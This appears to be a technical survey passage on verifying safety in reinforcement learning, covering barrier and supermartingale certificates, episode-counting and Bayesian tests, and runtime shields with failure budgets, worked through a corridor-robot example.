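*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) calls these functions barrier certificates and uses them to bound the probability that a system ever reaches an unsafe region. The method doesn't have to compute which states the system can reach. If the dynamics are polynomial, convex optimisation can search for a polynomial B.

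If the state includes the time remaining, the exact failure probability is a certificate, and by the theorem no certificate can be smaller. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) makes this connection with dynamic programming explicit by working backwards from the horizon. If a function bounds the failure probability with k steps left, the certificate condition ensures that the function also bounds it with k + 1 steps left. A certificate therefore has to satisfy only an inequality, not the dynamic programming equation, so it can be a much simpler function than the exact failure probability. Checking the inequality is enough to establish the bound, however the designer found the function.

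### A permitted increase per step

Suppose the corridor robot uses the policy with two fast steps at the end, whose true failure probability is 0.0473. A certificate that depends only on whether the robot is upright gives no useful bound, because it ignores the end of the corridor, and a robot that walked forever would certainly fall. If the certificate's value is b while the robot is upright and 1 after a fall, a fast step requires 0.98b + 0.02 ≤ b, so b must be at least 1.

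Including the number of completed steps in the state solves this. The exact certificate is then 0.02 before the last step, 0.0396 before the last two and 0.0473 at the entrance.

Alternatively, the designer can keep the simple function and let its expected value increase by a limited amount c_t at each step:

E[B(S_{t+1}) | S_t = x] ≤ B(x) + c_t.

In the proof, E[M_t] can now rise by at most c_t per step, so

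P(failure by time T) ≤ B(x₀) + c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{T−1}.

Let B be 0 while the robot is upright and 1 after a fall. The expected increase in B on each step is then the probability of falling on that step, which is 0.001 for a slow step and 0.02 for a fast one.

| Certificate for the policy with two fast steps | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| Exact, using the number of completed steps | 0.0473 |
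| Increase allowed to vary by step: 8 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.02 | 0.048 |
| One constant increase: 10 × 0.02 | 0.20 |

The bound of 0.048 is slightly too high because it counts the risk of each later step in full, even for a robot that has already fallen. The bound of 0.20 is much higher because it treats all ten steps as fast. An operator who requires a failure probability of at most 0.05 could accept the policy based on either of the first two certificates, but not the third. A certificate that exceeds 0.05 doesn't show that the policy is dangerous, since a better certificate may exist.

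Much of the literature on finite horizons uses a constant increase. Chen, Li and Yin review a version with a second parameter, which accounts for the fact that a trajectory can fail only once. In the corridor, it lowers the bound from 0.20 to 0.183, exactly the failure probability of the always-fast robot. The remaining error comes from using the same increase for slow and fast steps. Chen, Li and Yin also show that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary in unsafe states, and derive tighter bounds by relaxing them.

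Small increases add up over a long horizon. The humanoid in Mestres and colleagues' work makes 500 decisions per episode, so an increase of 0.0001 at each decision would use up a failure budget of 0.05.

### Learning a certificate

Polynomial certificates are poorly suited to neural network policies, so more recent work also represents the certificate as a neural network. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) does this for reach-avoid problems. To prove a success probability of p, the certificate V must be non-negative, at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state. Outside the target, it must decrease in expectation by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step wherever it is at most 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.95, V must therefore grow from at most 1 to at least 20 before the system can fail.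 Dividing V by 20 gives a certificate of the earlier kind, with a bound of 0.05 on the failure probability. The strict decrease also ensures that the system doesn't wander forever without reaching the target.

The algorithm starts with a policy from PPO and repeats four steps:

1. Train the certificate network, and usually the policy too, with a loss that penalises violations of the conditions at a set of sample states.
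2. Divide the state space into small cells and check the conditions in every cell.
3. If the check fails somewhere, add the offending states to the training samples.
4. Refine the cells and start again, until the check succeeds or time runs out.

Passing the conditions at the sample states is not a proof, because there are infinitely many states between them. The check in step 2 covers these with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V, moving the state by a distance τ changes V by at most L_V τ. The policy's action changes by at most L_π τ, where L_π is the policy's constant. The next state then changes by at most L_f (1 + L_π) τ, where L_f is the constant of the dynamics. So if V decreases in expectation at a grid point by more than

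τ L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1),

it also decreases at every state within distance τ of that point. If all three constants are 2 and τ is 0.01, the decrease at the grid point has to exceed 0.14. A smaller τ makes the condition easier to meet but requires more points.

The verifier uses interval bounds for the other parts of the check. It feeds a box of states into the network and computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. This bounds V in the starting and unsafe cells. To bound the expected value of V after a step, the verifier divides the possible random disturbances into cells, multiplies the upper bound on V for each cell by the cell's probability, and adds the results.

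Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a three-hour limit. They proved success probabilities of 93.3 percent for a simple linear system with limited controls, 92.1 percent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 percent for a collision-avoidance task. They compared it with an adapted version of an earlier method by Lechner and colleagues, which proves only that a system reaches its target. The adapted method gave 83.4 percent and 47.9 percent on the first two tasks and failed on the third. Including the unsafe set from the beginning therefore made a large difference, but none of the three results would satisfy an operator who requires 95 percent.

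### Whose policy gets the certificate

An operator with a finished policy wants a certificate for that policy, but the loop normally changes the policy to make certification easier. In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues started with policies trained with PPO for 20 iterations instead of 100. When they kept these policies fixed, certification failed on all three tasks. When they let the loop change them, it produced certified bounds of 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for collision avoidance, but still failed for the pendulum. The briefly trained policies may have been unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would fail to certify a safe fixed policy. The results also show that the certified policy can be quite different from the original, so its return needs measuring again.

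### Higher probabilities and more dimensions

Proving a very high success probability, such as 99.9999 percent, requires V to increase from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe set. A function this steep has a huge Lipschitz constant, so the cells must be tiny. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to increase from 0 to 13.8. In one of their numerical examples, for a probability of 99.99 percent, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, so with two state variables it needs about 3,600 times fewer points.

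Badings and colleagues also calculate smaller upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies together one bound per layer, which assumes the worst case occurs in every layer at once. They weight the neurons by how much they can affect the output and treat the activation functions more precisely. For a small example network, this reduces the bound from 10 to 4. Their verifier also refines only the cells where smaller cells could help.

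| Work | State variables | Proved success probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | 2 | 90.4% to 93.3% | Limit of 3 hours |
| Badings and colleagues | 2 | 99.9999% on four tasks | 42 to 175 seconds on average |
| Badings and colleagues | 3 | 99.9999% on one task, 99.99% on another | About 7 to 8 minutes on average |
| Badings and colleagues | 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 runs | Up to 90 minutes |

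These times exclude the policy's initial training. Badings and colleagues' loop also changes the policy, so these results are for policies adjusted during certification.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) extends neural certificates to stochastic differential equations, which describe systems under continuous noise. On a family of test systems with three to five state variables, it found certificates where an earlier method found none. It also trained controllers together with certificates for a reach-avoid probability of 0.95, including one for a noisy version of the chaotic, three-variable Lorenz system. Its certificates still don't scale beyond five dimensions.

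The main obstacle is that the check must cover the whole state space. Certificates avoid solving the dynamic programming equation, but the number of cells to check grows with each added variable, as it does in a dynamic programming grid. A humanoid has dozens of joint angles and velocities, so a direct proof for its walking policy is far beyond these methods.

### Certificates from reinforcement learning itself

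Reinforcement learning already estimates value functions, and using one as the certificate could avoid training a separate one. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for a class of goals that includes reaching a target and staying safe, if the policy achieves the goal with probability 1. In the simplest case, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step after it has reached the target for good. Its expected discounted return V then rises on average as it approaches the target, so 1/(1 − γ) − V falls on average, as a certificate must.

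Their experiments confirm the result on a small grid world, where they could calculate the value function exactly. The theorem doesn't apply to the corridor, since even the slowest policy falls occasionally. When the failure probability is above zero, a natural candidate is one minus the output of a critic that predicts the safety probability, such as the one in SPG-Actor-Critic. A perfect critic would give the exact failure probability, but even an imperfect one gives a valid bound if its values meet the conditions in unsafe states and a checker can bound how much the candidate increases at each step.

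### Counting episodes without a failure

Testing doesn't require a model or a check of the whole state space. The tester runs the finished policy in independent episodes and records whether each one fails. A policy with a safety probability of 0.95 or less completes n episodes without a failure with probability at most 0.95^n. To keep the chance of accepting such a policy at or below 1 percent, n must satisfy

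n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.95) = 89.8.

Ninety episodes without a failure establish a safety probability above 0.95 with 99 percent confidence. At the same confidence level, a small permitted failure probability δ requires about 4.6/δ episodes without a failure, so a bound of one in a million requires about 4.6 million. At ten seconds per episode, one robot would need almost a year and a half of continuous operation. A simulator running 4,096 copies at once would need about 1,100 batches, but its results apply only to the simulated robot.

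As with any estimate from repeated runs, the number of episodes needed does not depend on the number of state variables, so a walking humanoid needs the same 90 as the corridor robot.

A policy that barely meets the requirement will rarely pass such a test. The robot with two fast steps has a safety probability of 0.9527, but its probability of completing 90 crossings without a fall is only 0.013. Even the always-slow robot passes only 41 percent of the time, although its failure probability is a fifth of the limit.

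### Exact binomial intervals

The tester can allow some failures in exchange for running more episodes. If each episode fails independently with probability q, the number of failures in n episodes follows a binomial distribution. After k failures, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit on q at 99 percent confidence is the value at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability 1 percent. With no failures in 90 episodes, this limit is just under 5 percent.

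| Failures allowed | Episodes needed for q ≤ 0.05 | Always-slow robot passes | Robot with two fast steps passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 41% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 130 | 63% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 165 | 77% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 259 | 95% | 1.6% |

Allowing five failures gives the slow robot a much better chance of passing the test. It hardly helps the other robot, whose failure probability of 0.0473 is so close to the limit of 0.05 that it would need a test of roughly 80,000 crossings to have a 90 percent chance of passing. The certificate with a varying increase gave a bound of 0.048 by adding ten numbers.

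These limits are called "exact" to distinguish them from the common approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. After 3 falls in 200 crossings, the observed rate is 0.015 and the exact upper limit is 0.049. The approximation gives 0.035, which is too low. If there are no failures, the approximate limit is zero, even though a few safe crossings can't prove that the robot will never fall.

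The tester has to choose the number of episodes and the number of permitted failures before starting. Someone who plans 90 crossings, sees a fall, and then decides to continue to 130 has two chances to accept a bad policy, so the total probability of accepting one can exceed 1 percent.

### Bayesian verification

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) describes PSyCo, a framework that uses a Bayesian test to check whether a policy is safe enough. The designer specifies a required safety probability and a required confidence. The test starts with a uniform prior, which treats every safety probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After s safe episodes and v failures, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1. The confidence that the policy meets the safety requirement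 is the share of this distribution above the required safety probability. The algorithm updates this confidence after each episode and accepts or rejects the policy when the evidence is strong enough either way.

With no failures in n episodes, the confidence that the safety probability exceeds 0.95 is 1 − 0.95^(n+1). This reaches 99 percent after 89 episodes, one fewer than the exact test requires. The uniform prior is always equivalent to one extra safe episode, so the two methods nearly agree when n is fixed in advance. A more optimistic prior, equivalent to 20 safe episodes, would reduce the number of real ones needed to 70, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence to justify the other 20.

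Belzner and Wirsing tested the framework on two small simulated tasks with a required confidence of 98 percent. In the first, an agent had to follow a randomly moving particle closely, but there was a limit on how often it could come too close, which it had to meet in 85 percent of episodes. The trained policies satisfied the constraint slightly more often than required, although training could still produce policies that violated it. In the second task, an agent had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle, with a required probability of 0.9. The agent easily exceeded this, because reaching the target quickly also left less time for a collision.

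The training algorithm also uses the confidence. While the confidence is below 98 percent, the algorithm only reduces cost, and as the confidence rises further, it gives more weight to return. When Belzner and Wirsing replaced the confidence with the proportion of safe episodes, the policies became safer than necessary and had lower returns. But the training confidence pools episodes from many successive policies and their randomly altered versions, so it is weak evidence about the latest policy. The algorithm therefore runs a separate check on a fixed policy after every 1,000 training episodes, using up to 1,000 test episodes.

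### Stopping when the result looks good

PSyCo's check can stop after any episode, which gives a borderline policy many opportunities to pass. With a required safety probability of 0.85 and 98 percent confidence, the check accepts a policy after 24 safe episodes in a row, after 36 episodes with one failure, or after 47 with two. A policy whose safety probability is just below 0.85 has about a 4 percent chance of being accepted by episode 47, and that chance grows if the test continues. Belzner and Wirsing intend the 98 percent confidence to limit false verdicts to 2 percent. This limit holds on average if the safety probabilities of tested policies follow the uniform prior, but not for every individual policy.

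A betting test keeps the error below a fixed level even if the tester checks the results after every episode. The tester starts with an imaginary balance of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure probability is at least 0.05. Suppose that each safe episode multiplies the balance by 1.0263 and each failure halves it. If the claim is true, the expected balance never rises, because 0.95 × 1.0263 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1. The balance is then a non-negative supermartingale, so the argument that proved the certificate bound also shows that the probability of the balance ever reaching 100 is at most 1 percent (Ville's inequality). The tester can accept the policy as soon as the balance reaches 100. For the always-slow robot, this typically takes about 245 crossings, including two or three falls. If the tester stakes the whole balance every time, one failure ends the test, and acceptance again takes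 90 safe episodes.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, use betting to test a certificate after deployment. In their example, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance with probability 0.25. The certificate is its distance from the target, which decreases by 0.005 per step on average. On a slope that the designer didn't model, the robot slips more often, so the average decrease is smaller. The monitor's balance grows with each slip and shrinks with each forward step, and an alarm is raised when it reaches a chosen threshold. If the robot slipped half the time and the monitor always made its maximum bet, the balance would typically reach a threshold of 100 after about 34 steps. With that threshold, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent if the certificate's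 conditions still hold. An alarm is evidence against the certificate but doesn't mean that the robot will fail.

### Testing many policies and reporting the best

Training produces many policies, and testing them all and deploying the one with the fewest failures can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose that 20 policies each have a failure probability of 0.07, above the required maximum of 0.05, and each is tested for 100 episodes. The probability that at least one of them will fail three times or fewer is about 79 percent.

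Choosing a policy by its test result also undermines tests that are valid for a single policy. A policy with a safety probability of exactly 0.95 passes the 90-episode test about 1 percent of the time. The chance that at least one passes is 9 percent among 10 such policies and 63 percent among 100. A designer who reports only the successful test would still claim 99 percent confidence. PSyCo's periodic checks create the same risk, since a run of 60,000 training episodes includes 60 checks and a designer might keep the first policy that passes.

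One correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of policies. With 100 candidates, each test may then wrongly accept a policy with probability at most 0.0001, which requires 180 failure-free episodes instead of 90. This works even if the policies resemble one another, because the union bound doesn't assume independence.

Choosing a policy using earlier tests and then testing only that one on new episodes usually requires less testing. The final test needs 90 failure-free episodes, regardless of the number of candidates. If the chosen policy fails and the designer moves on to the next one, the permitted error has to cover both final tests.

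Certificates don't have this problem. A training loop can discard hundreds of candidate functions before finding one that passes the check, and the proof is just as valid as if the first candidate had passed.

### What each method needs and establishes

| | Certificate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | A model of the dynamics, including the noise, and a policy that the checker can analyse | A simulator or robot that can run the policy |
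| Starting states | Covers every state in the chosen set | Covers the average over the starts used |
| Chance of error from sampling | None | Up to 1% at 99% confidence |
| Main practical limit | Four or five state variables | About 4.6/δ episodes without a failure |
| If it doesn't succeed | No conclusion | Enough failures show that the policy is too risky |

The difference in starting states matters because the average failure probability can be low even when the probability from one starting state is high, as it was for the robot with two entrances. The tester can test a few starting states separately but can't test every state in a continuous range, so a certificate has a clear advantage there.

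Testing is the only practical choice for the humanoid at present. For the corridor robot with two fast steps, the certificate takes much less effort than testing, provided that the operator knows the fall probabilities, which usually come from data too. If the true risk of a fast step were 0.022 instead of the assumed 0.02, the robot would fall on 5.1 percent of crossings, but the certificate would still give a bound of 4.8 percent.

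## Shields that limit failure probability at run time

A shield is a runtime component that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces the action if it is too risky. It works with any policy, so it can protect even an untrained agent whose choices are mostly random. A certificate or a test, by contrast, applies to one finished policy, and further training makes the result out of date. Like certificates, most shields require the transition probabilities of the part of the model that determines failures.

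### Blocking every action that could fail

Alshiekh and co-authors brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, for tasks in which the agent must never fail. To build such a classical shield, the designer starts with the set of all safe states and removes every state where each available action has some chance of leaving the set. This may leave other states without a safe action, so the designer repeats the removal until nothing changes. For a car driving towards a wall, the first round removes the states where the car hits the wall on the next step even if it brakes. Later rounds remove the states that lead inevitably to those. Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent in the set, and the shield allows only such actions.

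This rule checks only the next step, but it protects the whole trajectory, because an agent that always moves to a state from which it can stay safe never fails. The shield never interferes with a perfectly safe agent, since such an agent proposes only permitted actions.

In the corridor, even a slow step can end in a fall, so the procedure removes every state in which the robot still has a step to take. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) extends the classical shield to such cases by allowing only the actions that keep the failure probability as low as possible. With this shield, the robot always moves slowly and leaves most of the allowed failure probability unused.

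### Judging each action on its own

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a looser rule. For each action, they compute the lowest failure probability that the agent can still achieve after taking it. A δ-shield allows the action if

δ × (lowest failure probability after this action) ≤ lowest failure probability over all actions.

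Here δ sets how strict the shield is and is not the tolerated failure probability. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

From the corridor's entrance, the robot falls with probability 0.029 if it takes one fast step and then nine slow ones, and with probability 0.010 if it takes ten slow steps. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.35, so the shield allows a fast first step if δ is at most 0.35. The ratio drops as the robot advances, because less unavoidable risk remains. The table shows what happens if the robot goes fast whenever the shield allows it.

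| δ | Fast steps allowed | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.010 |
| 0.30 | First two | 0.047 |
| 0.29 | First three | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | First six | 0.118 |
| 0.05 | All ten | 0.183 |

The operator's limit of 0.05 doesn't appear in the rule, so finding a suitable δ takes trial and error. A shield that blocked only actions with a failure probability above 0.05 would be no better. Each probability is calculated on the assumption that the robot takes only slow steps afterwards, so it never exceeds 0.029 for a fast step. The shield would therefore let the robot go fast all the way, contrary to that assumption.

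Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices can still make failure likely. They considered assuming the worst possible later choices instead, which would give a guarantee but could leave the agent with no permitted action in some states.

Their shield was still useful. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots while avoiding ghosts. The dots don't affect safety, so the shield's model could omit them, which reduced it from about 10^50 states to 10^12. The shield looked ten steps ahead and became less strict when the agent stopped making progress. During 300 training episodes against one ghost, the agent won 84 percent of its games with the shield and 4 percent without it. Against three ghosts, it won 7 percent with the shield and 1 percent without it. Against four, it never won, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep it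 from being surrounded.

### Two floors and a limit of 0.5

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fully solve the problem. Their example has five states. Suppose a lift takes a robot to the left or right floor of a split-level building, each with probability 0.5. On each floor, the robot can choose a safe route or a shortcut that always ends in a fall. The operator permits a failure probability of 0.5.

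| Choice on the left floor | Choice on the right floor | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | Safe route | 0 |
| Shortcut | Safe route | 0.5 |
| Safe route | Shortcut | 0.5 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | 1 |

Suppose the robot arrives on the left floor and proposes the shortcut. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a robot that would have taken the safe route on the right, even though that robot's policy is within the limit. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the shortcut on the right floor, because otherwise a robot that takes the shortcut on both floors would always fall. But this interferes with a robot that takes the shortcut only on the right, whose policy is also within the limit.

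The theorem states that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without altering some acceptable policy. Extra computation doesn't help, because whether the left shortcut is acceptable depends on what the robot would have done on the right, and the shield receives only the history of the present run and the proposed choice. The problem doesn't arise at a limit of zero, because each shortcut is then unacceptable whatever the robot does elsewhere.

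### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore has to make some assumption about the paths the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues build one shield for each extreme assumption.

The optimistic shield counts only the risk taken on the observed path, as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. Let F_min(s) be the lowest achievable failure probability from state s, and F_min(s, d) the lowest achievable after the choice d, which may be a random choice between actions. The shield allows a choice as long as

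Σ_k P(path up to step k) · [F_min(s_k, d_k) − F_min(s_k)] ≤ limit − F_min(s_0),

where the sum includes the choice under consideration. On either floor, the shortcut raises the lowest achievable failure probability from 0 to 1, and the robot gets to that floor with probability 0.5. The sum is 0.5, which is just within the limit. The shield therefore allows both shortcuts, and a robot that would take either one is certain to fall.

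The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible failure probability and adds up how much each choice has reduced it. It allows a risky action only after these reductions have brought that probability down to the limit. In the building example, the probability starts at 1, so the robot needs a reduction of 0.5. Only the safe route achieves this, so the shield blocks both shortcuts.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but its only safety guarantee is that the choices on the observed path are consistent with some acceptable policy. The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit and interferes only when the choices so far are consistent with some unacceptable policy.

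In the corridor, a robot that goes fast whenever the shield allows it falls with probability 0.047 under either shield. The optimistic shield allows two fast steps at the start and then requires slow ones, for a return of 11.53. The pessimistic shield requires eight slow steps and then allows two fast ones, which is the best deterministic plan, with a return of 11.81. The shields work here because a fallen robot makes no more choices, so only one path has decisions left to make.

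A robot that tosses a fair coin before each step creates many such paths. The optimistic shield weights each new risk by the probability of the exact sequence of slow and fast steps so far, and every toss roughly halves this probability. The sum never exceeds about 0.019 and the allowance is 0.040, so the shield lets the robot keep tossing the coin all the way across. The robot falls with probability 0.100, twice the limit.

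### Saturated shields

A shield is saturated if it is safe and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the building, one saturated shield allows the left shortcut and blocks the right one, and another does the reverse. Others allow the left shortcut with probability up to p and the right one with probability up to 1 − p, for any p between 0 and 1. The robot's failure probability is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. The same limit therefore has many saturated shields, and choosing between them means choosing which acceptable policies to rule out.

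Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing a complete one. Instead, they move towards one step by step, starting with the classical shield and going through a log of situations and proposed choices. For each entry, they calculate the failure probability of the worst policy the shield would allow if it also permitted that choice. If the probability is within the limit, they add the permission. The order of the entries matters, because an early permission can use up some of the allowed risk that a later, more valuable one would have needed.

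An online version needs no log. It starts with the classical shield and adds permissions after each episode, based on what the agent proposed. It must not add them during an episode. In the building, a shield that updated when the robot reached a floor would allow that floor's shortcut, because the other shortcut would still be blocked, and the robot would fall every time.

The experiments tested a greedy, a cautious and a random agent on each of four tasks. The table gives results for the greedy agent. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the shield permitted. The additive δ-shield blocks actions that raise the lowest achievable failure probability by more than a fixed amount.

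| Task and limit | Failure, no shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid, 0.10 | 0.125 | 2% allowed | Failure 0.000, 2% allowed | Failure 0.100, 20% allowed |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% allowed | Failure 0.479, about 100% allowed | Failure 0.047, 84% allowed |
| Small drone task, 0.20 | 0.240 | 21% allowed | Failure 0.240, about 100% allowed | Failure 0.160, 54% allowed |
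| Large drone task, 0.20 | 0.912 | 16% allowed | Failure 0.139, 92% allowed | Failure 0.197, 73% allowed |

The additive δ-shield often behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield at all. In the large drone task it met the limit and was more permissive than the online shield, though its construction did not guarantee this. The original δ-shield was no more permissive than the classical shield in any task, because the lowest achievable failure probability at the start was zero and any multiple of zero is zero. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative.

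The online shield handled at least 700 queries per second, even in a model with about 87,000 states, and the permissions took up less than 500 MB of memory. In most cases, 40,000 construction steps brought the share of allowed actions close to its maximum. The results don't include how much reward the agents earned. An agent that is still learning may keep entering situations for which the shield has no permissions yet.

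### A failure budget in the state

The theorem applies to shields that have to guess what the agent would do elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the guess by making the agent commit to a division of risk in advance. They add a number q to the state, which is the failure probability that the agent may still use from there on. At the start, q equals the operator's limit. With each action a, the agent also states the budget q(s′) that it will have in every possible next state s′. The shield accepts this only if

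Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q and q(s′) ≥ F_min(s′) for every s′.

The average of the new budgets can't exceed the old budget. Each next state's budget must be at least the failure probability that is unavoidable from that state, which is 1 if the state is unsafe.

At the entrance to the corridor, q is 0.05. A fast step leads to a fall with probability 0.02, and the fallen state takes a budget of 1. The upright state can then receive at most q′, where

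0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × q′ = 0.05,

so q′ is 0.0306. A second fast step leaves (0.0306 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.0108. Eight slow steps need 0.0080, so the shield accepts this as well. A third fast step would require at least 0.02 for the fall alone, which is more than the robot has, so it must go slow from then on.

The robot can also save its budget for later. After eight slow steps, 0.042 is left, and two fast steps need only 0.0396. The shield also lets the agent randomise, provided that its division of the budget stays within the total on average. After seven slow steps, the robot may take the eighth fast with probability 0.15 and still have enough budget for two more fast steps. This is the optimal policy from the linear program, with a return of 11.95. A shield restricted to deterministic plans could not allow it.

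In the building, the robot must divide its budget of 0.5 between the two floors before the lift moves. It can assign a budget of 1 to the left floor and 0 to the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. Each division (p, 1 − p) permits exactly what one of the saturated shields permits, but here the agent chooses the division and can learn which one earns the most reward.

### What the budget guarantees

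Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in the shielded model keeps its failure probability within the limit. The budget meets the conditions for a certificate, so the failure probability can't exceed the initial budget. This bound doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so it holds from the first training episode, and it applies to runs of any length. But it holds only while the agent uses its shield. Without the shield, a robot that has learned to request fast steps at every opportunity falls with probability 0.183.

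The proof requires a finite MDP with known safety dynamics, and an estimate of F_min that is never too low. Ordinary value iteration approaches F_min from below, so stopping it early can give an estimate that is too low. If it gave 0.005 instead of 0.0080 for eight slow steps, the shield could accept a budget of 0.006, which the robot would exceed even with its safest policy. The algorithm therefore uses interval iteration, which also calculates an upper bound.

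With the exact F_min, the best policy in the shielded model also has the highest return of all policies that meet the limit. With an upper bound on F_min, the return approaches this optimum as the bound becomes exact, provided that Slater's condition holds. The result holds even when the reward is discounted and failures are not. This case can require a policy with memory, and the budget serves as that memory.

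With the budget shield, the corridor robot would fall at most 50 times on average in its first 1,000 crossings, about half as often as with the ordinary Lagrange multiplier. An operator with one expensive robot could set the limit at 0.01 during training. This would allow at most 10 falls on average, but the robot would have hardly any fast steps to learn from.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained PPO inside the shield on six small environments, including grid worlds with lava or bombs and a Pac-Man game whose safety model has more than 100,000 states. The limits on failure probability ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within them throughout training and reached close to the maximum reward in the four grid worlds. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly when the most direct route led through lava. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also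 seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in all the environments. The paper presents these results as learning curves without a numerical summary. The shield also had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the safety dynamics, which PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to discover through failures.

### Budgets for expected cost

*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the idea to CMDPs without a known model. The budget x is now the expected cost that the agent may still incur. A learned function, the backup critic, estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action, and a backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate. For each action, the agent proposes a probability and a budget, which must be at least the critic's estimate. If the average of these budgets exceeds x, the shield mixes the proposal with the backup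 policy until the average equals x.

Suppose the corridor robot has x = 0.05 and proposes going fast with a budget of 0.09, enough for four fast steps. The backup action, going slow, needs 0.010. An equal mixture of the two needs 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.010 = 0.05, so the shield chooses between them with equal probability. Because the shield adjusts the probabilities before drawing the action, the robot stays within its budget in expectation even when the fast step is selected.

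After the action, a fixed rule divides the budget by giving every possible next state its own estimated minimum cost plus the same surplus. The agent can therefore no longer put more risk where it earns more reward. Suppose that the left shortcut in the building earns 10 before the fall, the right one earns 1, and the safe routes earn nothing. The 2025 shield lets the robot assign the whole budget to the left floor and earn 5 on average. Under the fixed rule, both floors receive 0.5, so the robot can take each shortcut only half the time and earns 2.75 on average. This lower reward is consistent with the paper's optimality theorem, which covers only deterministic environments.

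The safety theorem bounds the expected discounted cost at every stage of training by

x_0 + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c),

where x_0 is the initial budget, γ_c the discount factor for costs and Δ the critic's largest error in any state and for any action. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.001 adds 0.2 to the bound, four times the corridor's entire budget. To add no more than 0.01, the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.00005 everywhere. The designer can subtract a margin from the initial budget, but nobody knows Δ during training, and it is probably largest at the start, when the shield matters most. A critic trained beforehand would help. Hamel-de le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero, such as having few enough states to store a separate estimate for each one.

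ProSh's experimental results are more encouraging than its bound. On simulated tasks with continuous movements, it kept costs low throughout training. It was compared with five other algorithms, including CPO and two Lagrangian variants of TD3. Only a version of Sauté RL was similarly safe, and it earned less reward. These results, too, appear only as curves, and they cover average costs, not failure probabilities.

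### A backup policy and a limit for each step

The 2025 budget shield requires the agent to output a number for every possible next state, so learning gets harder as the number of possible next states grows. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler mechanism that doesn't require these outputs. It trains a backup policy only to avoid failure and gives each time step t its own risk limit ε_t. The shield allows an action if taking it and then following the backup policy leads to failure with probability below ε_t. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The transition probabilities can be known or, with weaker guarantees, learned.

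A blocked action also receives a value of zero in the agent's reward estimates. Otherwise, the agent may keep proposing a dangerous action with a high estimated reward, because the shield prevents it from observing the consequences.

According to the paper's theorem, the shielded agent fails with probability at most ε if the limits ε_t add up to at most ε and the backup policy's failure probability from the start is also at most ε. This bound omits the backup policy's own risk. In the corridor with ε = 0.042, for example, the limits could be 0.0215 and 0.0205 for the last two steps and zero before them. The always-slow backup policy then controls the first eight steps, and the shield allows two fast ones. All the theorem's conditions hold, but the robot falls with probability 0.047. Adding the backup policy's failure probability, here 0.010, to the bound makes it correct. A designer should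 therefore subtract that probability from ε before dividing the rest among the step limits.

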